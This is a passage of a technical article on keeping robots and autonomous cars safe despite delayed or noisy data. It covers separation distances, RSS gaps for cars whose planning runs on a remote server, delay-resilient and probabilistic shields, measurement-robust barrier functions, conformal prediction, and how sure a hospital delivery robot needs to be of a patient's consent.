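| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
| S | Required distance | 3.08 m |

This distance is three times the 1.0 m the robot needs when the person stands still. Even then, the formula guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by the time the person reaches it, so the person can still walk into it.

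*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rearranges the formula so that the delay appears in one place, multiplied by the combined speed of the robot and the person. For the delivery robot, that speed is 2.6 m/s, so every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.26 m to the required distance. Raising the delay from 0.3 s to 0.8 s increases the distance to 4.38 m. If the robot also slows to 0.5 m/s, the distance falls to about 2.8 m.

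Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed the robot may drive at with the space it has:

| Measured distance to the person | Highest speed, 0.3 s delay | Highest speed, 0.8 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 0.97 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.39 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

With a delay of 0.8 s, the robot must nearly stop whenever someone comes within 1.5 m, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor.

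A slow robot arm with a short delay needs far less room. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes an arm moving at 0.3 m/s, a person moving at 0.8 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s. With those values, the arm needs about 0.33 m plus its own stopping distance. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system for a factory robot with a large workspace. The system recalculates the distance around each part of the robot every 0.1 s. It increased total production time by 11% compared with running the robot without safety interventions.

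ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2:2025) now includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Its binding Annex L covers the separation distance, so builders should check the 2016 formula used here against it before relying on the formula. The standard excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of moving a robot on a mobile platform. The hospital can therefore use the calculation for its delivery robot, but can't claim that the standard covers the robot.

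The inputs also change as a robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, load, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors as causes. In its worked example, the required distance starts at about 1.90 m. A 60 ms increase in reaction time adds 0.156 m, weaker brakes add 0.70 m, and greater sensor uncertainty adds 0.10 m, which brings the required distance to 2.86 m. At a measured distance of 2.0 m, the robot would pass the original check but be 0.86 m too close. Staff should repeat the stopping tests during the robot's life, with a full load and on the most slippery floor it will use.

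A humanoid's stopping time varies with how it balances and which part of its stride it is in. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest time measured and doesn't present the resulting distance as certified.

Barrier functions also need an allowance for reaction time, because the basic version assumes that braking starts at once. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) bases the safety margin on the smallest distance predicted while the robot reacts and stops. As in the RSS proof, that minimum can occur at only a few moments, including the end of the reaction time and the moment the robot stops.

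### Moving a car's planning to a remote server

A car can save energy and computing power by sending some calculations to a server, but the wireless link adds delay. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, use RSS to decide when that delay is acceptable. In their system, the server plans the car's path, and the car takes over planning again when the traffic gets too close.

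The response time was how long a simulated car took to react when an object appeared in front of it. Over 500 runs, the 99th percentile response time was 0.319 s when the car did its own planning and 0.450 s when the server did it. Switching back took 96 ms on average, or 54 ms if the car had prepared for it.

They add a "guarded" state to the usual safe and dangerous ones. In this state, the gap is too small for the server's response time but still large enough for the car to switch back and respond by itself, which takes 0.054 + 0.319 = 0.373 s. For two cars at 50 km/h, with the accelerations used above, the states would be:

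| Gap | State | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| More than 21.7 m | Safe | Uses the server's plan |
| 20.0 to 21.7 m | Guarded | Still uses the server's plan, but runs its own planner at a low rate in preparation |
| Less than 20.0 m | Dangerous | Switches to its own planner and brakes |

Before a car begins to use the server, the published procedure checks the gap only against the car's own response time. At 19.5 m, the car would pass that check and hand its planning to the server, then fail the next check and have to take it back. Requiring the full 21.7 m before the handover would prevent this.

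Dehler and colleagues compared the RSS method with two of their earlier systems in six simulated scenarios, running each system ten times per scenario. With RSS, cars generally used the server for less time, especially at intersections, but they also spent much less of that time in situations that RSS classifies as dangerous. On average, a car spent 15.5 time steps in the guarded state before the situation became dangerous, which left enough time to prepare.

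This shows that the switching works as intended. It is weaker evidence that the cars are safer, because Dehler and colleagues measure danger with the same rule that the method uses to switch, and they don't compare the number of collisions.

They also made eight drives on public roads in Ulm, Germany, where a second car deliberately created dangerous situations. They raised the response times to 0.789 s and 0.87 s, partly to account for real sensors and partly to make critical situations easier to create.

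| What happened on the road | Times |
|---|---|
| The gap recovered from guarded to safe, so the car avoided an unnecessary switch | 7 |
| The gap went from safe to guarded to dangerous, so the car had prepared to switch | 6 |
| The gap went straight from safe to dangerous, so the car had not prepared | 4 |

The car was therefore unprepared in four of the ten cases that became dangerous. One reason may be that the two response times differed by only 0.081 s on the road, compared with 0.131 s in the simulation. If switching still took 0.054 s, the guarded state would cover only about 0.6 m at 50 km/h, and another car could cross that distance between two checks.

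### Is the 99th percentile a safe bound?

Dehler and colleagues acknowledge that a car running ten cycles a second would exceed its 99th-percentile response time about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle starts 0.1 s later and will very probably finish on time.

Most late cycles are harmless, because a late response matters only if the lead car brakes hard at that moment and the gap is already close to the minimum. But a car would have about 360 late cycles an hour, and RSS is supposed to guarantee safety even in the worst case.

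The argument also supports a longer response time than the one they use. If one cycle is late and the next is on time, the car may respond 0.1 s + 0.450 s = 0.550 s after the first measurement. At 50 km/h, that requires a gap of 24.0 m instead of 21.7 m. Two late cycles in a row would add another 0.1 s. This would happen about once every 17 minutes if delays were independent. It may happen more often, because network congestion can slow many messages in a row and later results may have to queue behind a late one.

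The measurements can't show how long the longest delays are. Only about five of 500 runs lie beyond the 99th percentile, and all of them came from a simulation. The 54 ms switching time is an average, so switching will sometimes take longer.

The car could enforce a limit by switching to its own planner whenever the server hasn't answered within 0.450 s. It would need another 0.054 s to switch and up to 0.319 s to respond, and the total of 0.823 s requires a gap of 30.2 m. Keeping the car's own planner running all the time would shorten the gap but lose much of the benefit of using a server. For a system that people's lives depend on, the larger gap is easier to defend than one based on a percentile, and at least the limit on waiting for the server no longer depends on how the network behaves.

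### Shields that allow for delay

A distance formula works when a robot can compensate for late data by keeping more distance. For rules about sequences of actions, engineers can design a shield that accounts for the delay. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues compute shields that remain safe when the information is up to δ steps old.

A delay-resilient shield uses the last state it received and a queue of the actions the robot has sent since then. From these it works out the "forward set", which contains every state the robot could be in now. It allows a new action only if the robot could still stay safe from every state in that set.

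Suppose the delivery robot and a person are in a corridor divided into squares, and each can move one square per step. The robot must never drive into the person. Its latest information is two steps old and puts the person five squares ahead. The robot has sent the command "forward" twice since then.

1. The two moves have reduced the distance from five squares to three, if the person stood still.
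2. The person may have walked up to two squares in either direction, so the distance is now anything from one to five squares.
3. Another step forward could cause a collision if the distance is one or two squares, because the person may step forward too.
4. The shield blocks "forward" and makes the robot wait.

An ordinary shield that treated the old information as current would measure five squares and let the robot drive on.

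The obvious way to compute such a shield is to treat each combination of a state and a queue as a new state. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, every original state becomes 27 states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues keep the number of states manageable with an incremental algorithm that solves the game first without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the robot can't stay safe from a state with a short delay, it can't with a longer one either, so the algorithm removes that state before continuing.

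When data is late, the safety a shield can guarantee depends on how many recent actions it remembers as well as on the current state. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves that if the delay is δ steps and a shield remembers only the last μ actions, it can guarantee safety only from states at least δ − μ + 1 steps away from losing control of the game. With a delay of three steps, a shield with no memory needs to be at least four steps away, while one that remembers the last three actions needs to be only one step away.

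The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driver program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield controlled only one of them. In the other, pedestrians were near a crossing. Each step in both scenarios lasted 0.5 s. They also tested a robot that collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it.

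| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute the intersection shield | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Time to compute the pedestrian shield | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |
| Treasures collected on the grid | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Shield interventions in 2,000 grid steps | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

The shields prevented every collision at the intersection, and the car never broke the pedestrian rule. With longer delays, the car braked earlier, and the shield often switched on and off because the worst case it guarded against didn't happen. On the grid, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures with a delay of three steps.

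The computing time grows by a factor of about 3.5 with each extra step of delay. If that continued, the intersection shield would take about a day to compute for a delay of eight steps. The delivery robot would have the same problem if its shield used 0.1 s steps and the delay were 0.8 s. Longer steps would reduce the computation but describe the robot's movement less accurately. In the pedestrian test, this inaccuracy sometimes led the car into states for which the shield had no safe action. The car didn't break the rule, but the shield's guarantee no longer applied. Cano Córdoba lists undefined behaviour outside the model and excessive caution as limitations of the method.

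### Worst-case and probabilistic delay

*Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) models how the delay changes from one step to the next, so its shield can use the fresher information that usually arrives rather than always assuming the longest delay. The shield tracks the latest known state, the actions since then and the current delay, and uses them to compute the probability that each possible action can still keep the robot safe.

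Unlike ordinary probabilistic shields, the method also limits the total risk of a task. It raises the threshold for individual actions until the calculated probability of staying safe throughout the task reaches the target.

In one test, a remote computer used busy Wi-Fi to control a one-tenth-scale car as it followed another car indoors. The car had to stay at least 0.2 m behind the leader. It broke this limit without a shield, but kept to it with a shield that assumed the maximum delay and with one that used the probabilities of different delays. The probabilistic shield let the car follow more closely, and the difference was statistically significant.

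The computation takes longer, as their simulations show:

| Delay model | Car-following: states | Time | Grid: states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 484 | 0.015 s | 8,192 | 1.7 s |
| Always 3 steps | 60,500 | 2.2 s | 1,024,000 | 24 min |
| Varies from 0 to 3 steps | 75,504 | 34 s | 1,277,952 | 66 min |

These times matter little if engineers compute the shield once, before the robot starts work. The probabilities are a bigger concern, because they come from measurements of one network. A hospital's Wi-Fi may behave differently at visiting time, or after someone moves a metal cabinet. The shield still needs a maximum delay, and its guarantee fails if a message takes longer. On the real cars, the researchers required an action to have a 95% probability of being safe, which would be far too low for a robot among patients.

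The delivery robot should assume the worst-case delay when applying Rule A, because a mistake there could injure someone. A probabilistic model suits choices where a mistake only wastes time, such as whether to wait for a lift or take a longer route.

Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate the current state from old observations. In *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such a system on data without delays, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks with various delays. This could help the planner make better proposals, but an estimate of the most likely state leaves out less likely ones, so the check still has to allow for a person doing something unexpected.

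### Lost and out-of-order messages

Messages can also get lost or arrive out of order. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that information arrives in order, so software has to sort the messages before their shield can use them. Narasimhan and colleagues timestamp each observation and copy the timestamp onto the command the remote computer calculates from it. The robot can then work out the age of the observation behind each command. If nothing arrives, that age grows by one step.

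Suppose the delivery robot's scanner produces a reading every 40 ms, and Rule A accepts readings up to 0.1 s old. The monitor could handle a bad stretch like this:

| Step | What arrives | Newest reading | Its age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reading from step 9 | Step 9 | 40 ms | Use it |
| 11 | Nothing | Step 9 | 80 ms | Keep using it |
| 12 | Reading from step 11 | Step 11 | 40 ms | Use it |
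| 13 | Reading from step 10 | Step 11 | 80 ms | Ignore the older reading |
| 14 | Nothing | Step 11 | 120 ms | Too old, so start the fallback |

If the monitor used whichever message arrived last, it would replace newer information with older information at step 13. At step 14, it must not take the lack of a message to mean that the corridor is empty. The scanner's software should therefore send a message after every scan, even when it finds nobody.

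Errors in the clocks cause errors in the calculated age of each reading. If the scanner's clock runs 50 ms ahead of the monitor's, every reading seems 50 ms newer than it is, and the monitor will accept data up to 150 ms old. A timestamp can also be later than the measurement itself, as Wu and colleagues found with their camera. The delay budget has to include both errors.

Rule B also has a delay budget, measured in minutes. In the invented example, the robot's copy of the patient's record may be ten minutes old. If a patient withdraws consent and a nurse takes five minutes to record it, the robot could still enter up to 15 minutes after the patient said no. A faster computer wouldn't shorten this delay. The hospital could have the record system send each change to the robot immediately, but the nurse's five minutes would remain. Asking the patient at the door would give the robot an answer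 that is only seconds old, if it can tell who is speaking.

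## Deciding on noisy or mistaken data

Rule A's distance includes 0.2 m for errors in measured positions, which is enough if the robot detects a person but slightly misjudges where they are. That margin doesn't help if the scanner misses the person, or if the robot mistakes a visitor's "come in" for the patient's.

### Four kinds of error

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides a car's perception errors into three kinds. The car may misjudge another road user's position or speed, fail to detect them, or mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) describes another source of uncertainty, which is whether the situations the system meets and its sensors still match those it was trained on.

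| Kind of error | Example on the ward | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | The scanner reports 3.0 m when the person is 2.9 m away | An error interval |
| Missed or invented object | The scanner misses someone behind a trolley, or reports a "ghost" in a mirror | A different kind of sensor, or treating hidden space as occupied |
| Wrong classification | The robot takes a visitor's voice for the patient's | More evidence, weighed by probability |
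| Model doesn't fit | The makers measured the scanner's errors on matt floors, and the hospital has polished ones | Noticing the change and calibrating again |

Errors can also begin before the robot senses anything. Czarnecki and Salay point out that the people who label training data may understand the same concept differently. If they disagree about whether a mumble counts as consent, the detector will learn from contradictory examples.

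### Kept, broken or unknown

When a person is walking towards the robot, Rule A requires at least 2.88 m between them, before any allowance for sensor error. Suppose the scanner reads 3.0 m and may be wrong by 0.2 m either way. The true distance is then between 2.8 and 3.2 m, so the margin is between −0.08 and 0.32 m. The reading is not accurate enough to show whether the robot is keeping the rule, and the robot's monitor should report that.

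| Reading | Margin over 2.88 m | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m | 0.12 to 0.52 m | Kept |
| 3.0 m | −0.08 to 0.32 m | Unknown |
| 2.6 m | −0.48 to −0.08 m | Broken |

*RobTL* (2022), a logic for stating how well a system tolerates disturbances, uses the same test and gives an unknown verdict if the threshold lies inside the confidence interval. Other monitors use only the worst end of the interval. The one in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) triggers a safety override whenever the worst-case margin is negative. This is safe, but it treats readings of 3.0 m and 2.6 m alike, even though the robot may only need to slow down a little at 3.0 m and has already broken the rule at 2.6 m.

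Many rules combine several conditions, so the monitor also needs to know what "unknown" does to the result. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) uses the standard three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene. "True and unknown" is unknown, but "false and unknown" is false, because the missing answer can't change the result. Rule B bans entry when consent is missing and there is no alarm:

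| Consent missing? | No alarm? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Unknown | No | No |
| No | Unknown | No |

If the robot loses contact with the alarm system, this matters only at the doors of patients who have not consented.

Kleene's rules can give "unknown" even when the answer is certain, because they don't account for connections between the unknowns. Suppose the robot has detected that one person is in the corridor but can't determine on which side. "On the left" and "on the right" are both unknown, so "on the left or on the right" also comes out as unknown, even though it is true. The monitor in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) avoids this by checking whether everything observed so far settles the whole rule, which requires a model of the system.

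*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) splits the verdict "unknown" into more specific ones, such as "unknown, but it will never be violated". A monitor that returns this verdict no longer has to treat the missing information as a danger.

### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

The basic barrier function calculates the safety margin h from the robot's estimate of its own state. If the estimate is too optimistic, the filter keeps the estimated robot safe while the real one crosses the limit. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a term for this error. Their filter allows a command u only if

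dh/dt − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ −γh

The filter calculates h and its rate of change at the estimated state, and ε is the largest error the estimate can have. A and B describe how fast the other terms can change with the state. B multiplies the size of the command because the same command may have different effects in different states, so strong commands are riskier when the robot's state is uncertain.

The method assumes that the error never exceeds ε. If that is true, and the filter can always find a command that meets the condition, a robot that starts safe stays safe.

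For the delivery robot approaching someone who stands still, the margin was h = 2ad − v², where a is its braking rate. An error of 0.2 m in the distance d could make the true margin 0.4 lower than the calculated one. The highest allowed acceleration therefore falls from γh/(2v) − a to γ(h − 0.4)/(2v) − a. At 1.0 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Measured distance | Basic filter | Measurement-robust filter |
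|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.0 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 | −0.2 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | −0.5 m/s² | −0.7 m/s² |
| 0.7 m | −0.8 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² (full braking) |
| 0.5 m | −1.0 m/s² | −1.2 m/s² (more than the brakes can do) |

The robust filter has no solution in the last row. A robot that has followed the filter from further away won't reach that point at full speed, but somebody could step out of a doorway half a metre ahead. Dean and colleagues' filter can relax the condition at a penalty so that it always returns a command, but the guarantee no longer strictly holds when the condition is relaxed.

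In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a real Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. It drove at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from its starting point and used a camera to estimate its position. After comparing the camera with a motion-capture system, the team set ε to 0.4 m. With the standard filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both stayed within the limit.

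This shows the failure and the repair clearly, but only in one simple scenario. Cosner and colleagues also estimated some of the constants in the condition by sampling states in simulation, which can miss the largest value. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds the same failure in simulation, where a regular filter breaks the safety limit when the estimate is too optimistic.

The hardest part is justifying ε. In one of their simulations, Dean and colleagues trained a model to estimate a Segway's position and tilt from 800 camera images, and assumed an error of at most 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, but strictly speaking the theorem no longer covered it. They note that machine learning usually aims for a small average error, while the guarantee needs a bound at every state. In their error model, the bound at a given state is

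Lr + σ/√N

where N is the number of training examples within a distance r of that state, L describes how fast the error can grow with distance from an example, and σ reflects noise in the training data. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second part. Engineers should therefore collect the most data where the robot has the least room for error, instead of spreading their tests evenly.

A bound of this kind accounts for small errors in a person's detected position, but it doesn't help if the robot fails to detect the person at all, because there is then no distance to correct.

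### Shields that track every possible state

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) handle hidden facts with a shield that lists every state the robot could be in. The shield adds the states that could follow each action and removes those that each observation rules out. Like the shields for late data, it allows an action only if the robot could still stay safe from every listed state, but here a good observation can shorten the list.

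If a trolley blocks the delivery robot's view, the list has two entries, "corridor clear" and "person behind the trolley". The shield blocks driving past, because that is unsafe in the second case, but allows moving aside to look, which is safe in both. If the robot then sees that the space behind the trolley is empty, it deletes the second entry and may drive past.

To keep the robot out of forbidden states, the shield needs a model that includes every change that could happen. The model doesn't need probabilities, because the shield tracks every state with a chance above zero. If the robot must also be able to reach a goal, the model must also leave out any change that can't happen.

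Carr and colleagues tested the shields on learning programs in six simulated grid worlds, with tasks such as avoiding moving robots and managing fuel. The table gives the number of safety violations for one learning method, averaged over the six worlds. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode had at most one violation.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
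| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving a program the list of possible states without the shield did not make it safe. Programs trained with a shield learned to avoid many of the unsafe actions it would block, but even the gradual method left programs that committed a few violations, so a robot working among patients should keep its shield.

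The approach has trouble with sensors that make random mistakes. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000, an empty scan can't rule out someone behind the trolley. That possibility stays on the list however often the robot looks, so the robot never drives past. The engineers could leave such misses out of the model, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover them. To use a sensor that occasionally makes mistakes, the robot has to reason with probabilities.

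### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into an error interval with a known chance of being right. Engineers can add it to a trained model without changing the model:

1. Collect n test cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Measure the model's error in each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up.
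4. Put an interval of that size around each new estimate.

Suppose the hospital tests the scanner 99 times and accepts a miss rate of 5%. It takes the 95th smallest error, say 0.17 m, and treats each new distance as accurate to within 0.17 m. The new error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it is no larger than 0.17 m is at least 95%.

The method assumes that the new case and the test cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, they have to come from the same mix of situations. The method makes no assumption about how good the model is or what pattern its errors follow.

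The guarantee is also only an average, so the scanner could be right 99% of the time by day and much less often at night. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the hospital would need at least 999 tests. A 5% miss rate per reading would mean many misses during one trip. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on the largest error from each test trip, so that the 95% guarantee applies to whole trips.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a shield. The example system guides an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. A neural network produces a set of positions the aircraft might be in, and the shield allows a turn only if it would be safe from all of them. In the paper's tests, the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

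The intended guarantee is that, with the chosen probability, each individual action leaves the aircraft somewhere it could still stay safe if its perception were perfect from then on. Even this would require calibration images from the same mix of positions that the shielded aircraft will visit, and the shield itself affects that mix.

### When the calibration no longer fits

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured how often the guarantee can fail for their system, which estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. Images from orbit rarely come with the exact position and orientation, so engineers calibrate on computer-generated images. On real images, this calibration led to "silent failures" in up to 43.5% of cases, in which the system produced a plausible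 set of positions and orientations that left out the true one.

They then used image-translation models to make the artificial images look real, and recalibrated. Because this changes the lighting and texture but not the geometry, the known answers remain correct. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3%. The method restored the promised accuracy only for miss rates of 10% or more, which is far too loose for deciding whether a person is in the way. It also needs real images from the new conditions, although these can be unlabeled.

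If something measurable causes the change, the robot can adjust to it. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make a robot's error intervals depend on conditions such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial examples of how people or vehicles move at the current density. The planner calibrates on these examples and adds a margin in case the generative model is wrong. In simulation, an earlier method with one fixed calibration led to more safety violations. A robot on a ward might similarly use separate calibrations for quiet nights and visiting hours.

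Other recent guarantees also hold only if conditions change within limits. The method in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) stays close to its promised accuracy if the model's errors change gradually between situations and the calibration examples are close enough together. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) reduce the loss of accuracy on image-recognition tests, but their system gives larger sets of possible answers, which would make a robot wait more.

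A robot can also invalidate its own calibration by changing its safety margins. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such changes affect how robots behave, and therefore the errors they make. If the delivery robot starts giving people more room, for example, they may learn that it always yields and step in front of it more often.

Wear and sensor drift have the same effect, according to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect failures in a two-armed robot. The method's guarantee limits the rate of false alarms but not the number of missed failures, which a hospital would care about most.

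Czarnecki and Salay suggest monitoring how often the robot meets inputs unlike its training data. One method trains a network to compress and rebuild the training examples, then treats any new input the network rebuilds badly as unfamiliar. If the delivery robot's count of unfamiliar scans jumps after the hospital polishes its floors, staff should recalibrate before trusting the old intervals.

### How sure must the robot be about consent?

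Suppose the delivery robot asks at the door whether it may come in, and a speech detector classifies the reply. In this invented example, 30% of patients consent, and the detector is right 95% of the time whether or not the patient consents.

Out of 1,000 visits, 300 patients consent, and the detector reports "yes" for 285 of them. The other 700 don't consent, but the detector reports "yes" for 35. A "yes" is therefore correct in 285 of 320 cases, or 89%. This is lower than the detector's 95% accuracy because most patients don't consent, which leaves more chances for a false "yes".

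Whether 89% is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If the hospital considers a wrongful entry 20 times as bad as a needless wait, the robot should enter only if

20 × (1 − p) < 1 × p

where p is the probability of consent. This means p must be above 20/21, or 95.2%, so after one "yes" the robot should ask again. A robot that enters after one "yes" is treating a wrongful entry as at most about eight times as bad as a wait, whether or not anybody chose that figure.

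A second "yes" raises the probability of consent to 99.4% if its errors are independent of the first. Two readings from the same microphone are not independent, because a television or a visitor's voice can cause the same error twice. If half of the detector's mistakes repeat on the second try, about 278 of the consenting patients produce two "yes" readings, but so do about 18 of the others. The probability is then only 94%, which is still too low for the robot to enter. Pressing a button beside the bed would be better evidence than a second reply through the same microphone.

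The result also depends on the assumption that 30% of patients consent at night. If only 10% do, a patient with one "yes" has consented in only 68% of cases. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guaranteed accuracy no longer held when the frequency of each class in a set of test images was changed. If engineers know the new frequencies in advance, they can reweight the calibration data to match.

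An alarm makes wrongly staying out of a room worse than wrongly entering it. If ignoring an emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary entry, the robot should go in whenever the probability that the alarm is real and comes from this room is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A damaged message with a 10% chance of referring to this room would be enough.

Some limits shouldn't depend on this calculation. For example, if a patient's record contains an explicit refusal, the hospital may reasonably decide that no number of "yes" readings from a microphone can override it.

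### What RSS assumes about the road

The RSS formula guarantees a safe gap only if the numbers put into it are right. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined those numbers with funding from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. They found several reasons why a car may not know how hard it, or the car ahead, can brake:

- **Friction.** Ice, water and gravel reduce grip, and two cars can brake on different surfaces. The lead car's tyres may follow a cleared track while the other car's are on ice beside it.
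- **Slope and curves.** On a downhill road, gravity works against the brakes and the tyres press less firmly on the surface. Turning also uses some of the grip needed for braking.
- **Unknown brakes.** The lead car may have better brakes or tyres than expected, while the following car's own brakes may be wet, worn or overheated.

They also found a collision that the original formula misses. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so if the following car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the lead car's even though the two would collide before stopping. Hasuo's proof excludes this case by assuming that the lead car can brake harder.

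Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The lead car can brake at 0.5 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the following car at 1 g. The following car takes 0.5 s to respond and may accelerate at 0.3 g until then. The original formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the cars get closer for a while:

1. During the response time, the lead car slows to 22.5 m/s and the following car speeds up to 26.5 m/s. The gap shrinks by 1.0 m.
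2. Once the following car brakes, it takes another 0.8 s to match the lead car's speed. The gap shrinks by a further 1.6 m.
3. After that, the following car is slower and the gap grows again.

The cars therefore need a gap of at least 2.6 m. Koopman and colleagues add this calculation for cases where the following car brakes harder than the lead car and is moving faster at the end of the response time. In those cases, the following car must keep the larger of the two distances.

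Perception errors also require a larger gap, because the formula treats the positions and speeds as known. Engineers can account for these errors by using the worst-case value from each error interval. For the two cars at 50 km/h with a response time of 0.319 s, the minimum gap was 18.9 m. If the lead car may be 1 m/s slower than it appears and the measured gap may be 0.5 m too long, the measured gap must be at least 21.0 m. This doesn't help if the sensors miss the lead car, because the formula then has no position or speed for it.

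### Dividing the road into narrow conditions

Using the worst value for every input soon makes the required gap impractical. Koopman and colleagues calculated these distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s:

| Lead car's hardest braking | Following car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | At 0.4–0.5 g | At 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 38.4 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 70.3 m | 40.5 m |
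| Above 1 g | 727.2 m | 102.2 m | 72.4 m |

The bottom row sets no upper limit on how hard the lead car can brake, so the distances there are long enough even if that car stops instantly. But no one would accept a car that kept a 727 m gap on a dry summer road.

Their solution is to divide the operating conditions into many narrow sets, called micro operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry motorway and another steep hills with ice. For each set, engineers prove that the car is safe under the worst values within it. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right set. It can use indirect evidence to choose. For example, it can switch to the ice settings before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. If conditions fall outside every set, the car takes a defensive action such as stopping.

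A hospital could do the same for wet and dry floors. If a wet floor halves the delivery robot's braking deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the distance required for Rule A rises from 3.08 m to 5.18 m. Requiring 5.18 m everywhere would stop the robot in most corridors. With two sets of conditions, the robot needs that much room only where the floor may be wet, and it should assume the floor is wet until it has evidence that it is dry.

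The scheme makes the proofs easier, but safety now depends on selecting the right set of settings. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between sets for later work. If a car switches to its ice settings one second after reaching the ice, then for that second it relies on a proof that assumes the earlier road conditions.

### Worst-case bounds or probabilities?

Koopman and colleagues decided against putting probability distributions into RSS because that would give up much of the benefit of a formal proof. A worst-case bound is also easier to check, since a single error larger than the bound disproves it. The bound also doesn't depend on whether errors are independent. Assuming independence made two replies heard through one microphone seem like stronger evidence than they were.

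But a bound on sensor error usually rests on probability too. Suppose engineers measure 3,000 distances and never see an error above 0.2 m. If the tests are independent and typical, they can be 95% confident that larger errors occur in fewer than about one reading in 1,000, but they can't rule them out. Koopman and colleagues likewise say that using an arbitrary limit that is only probably true "simply buries the problem". Some errors have no useful bound. Speech recognition can fail any number of times in a row, so a robot that required certainty about consent would never enter.

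*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned model with a fixed safety check. The model ranks possible actions by how likely each is to cause a collision, and the check can reject any of them. In 600 simulated episodes, adding the ranking to the fixed check raised the success rate by 7 percentage points and reduced the share of collisions that the system failed to predict from 21% to 14%. That miss rate is tolerable because the model only chooses among actions the check has passed, but it would be unacceptable in the final check itself. The fixed check still depends on the sensors being right about which space is empty.

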